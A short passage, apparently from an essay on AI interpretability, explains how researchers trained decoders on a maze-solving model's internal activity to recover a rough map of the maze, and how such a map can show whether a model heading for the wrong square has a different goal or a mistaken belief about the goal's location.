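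Evidence from inside a system can also help separate its goals from its beliefs, which behaviour alone could not do for the medical AI. Arghal and colleagues trained simple decoders on their model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model heads for the wrong square, a map like this can help show whether it is pursuing something else or has the goal's location wrong.
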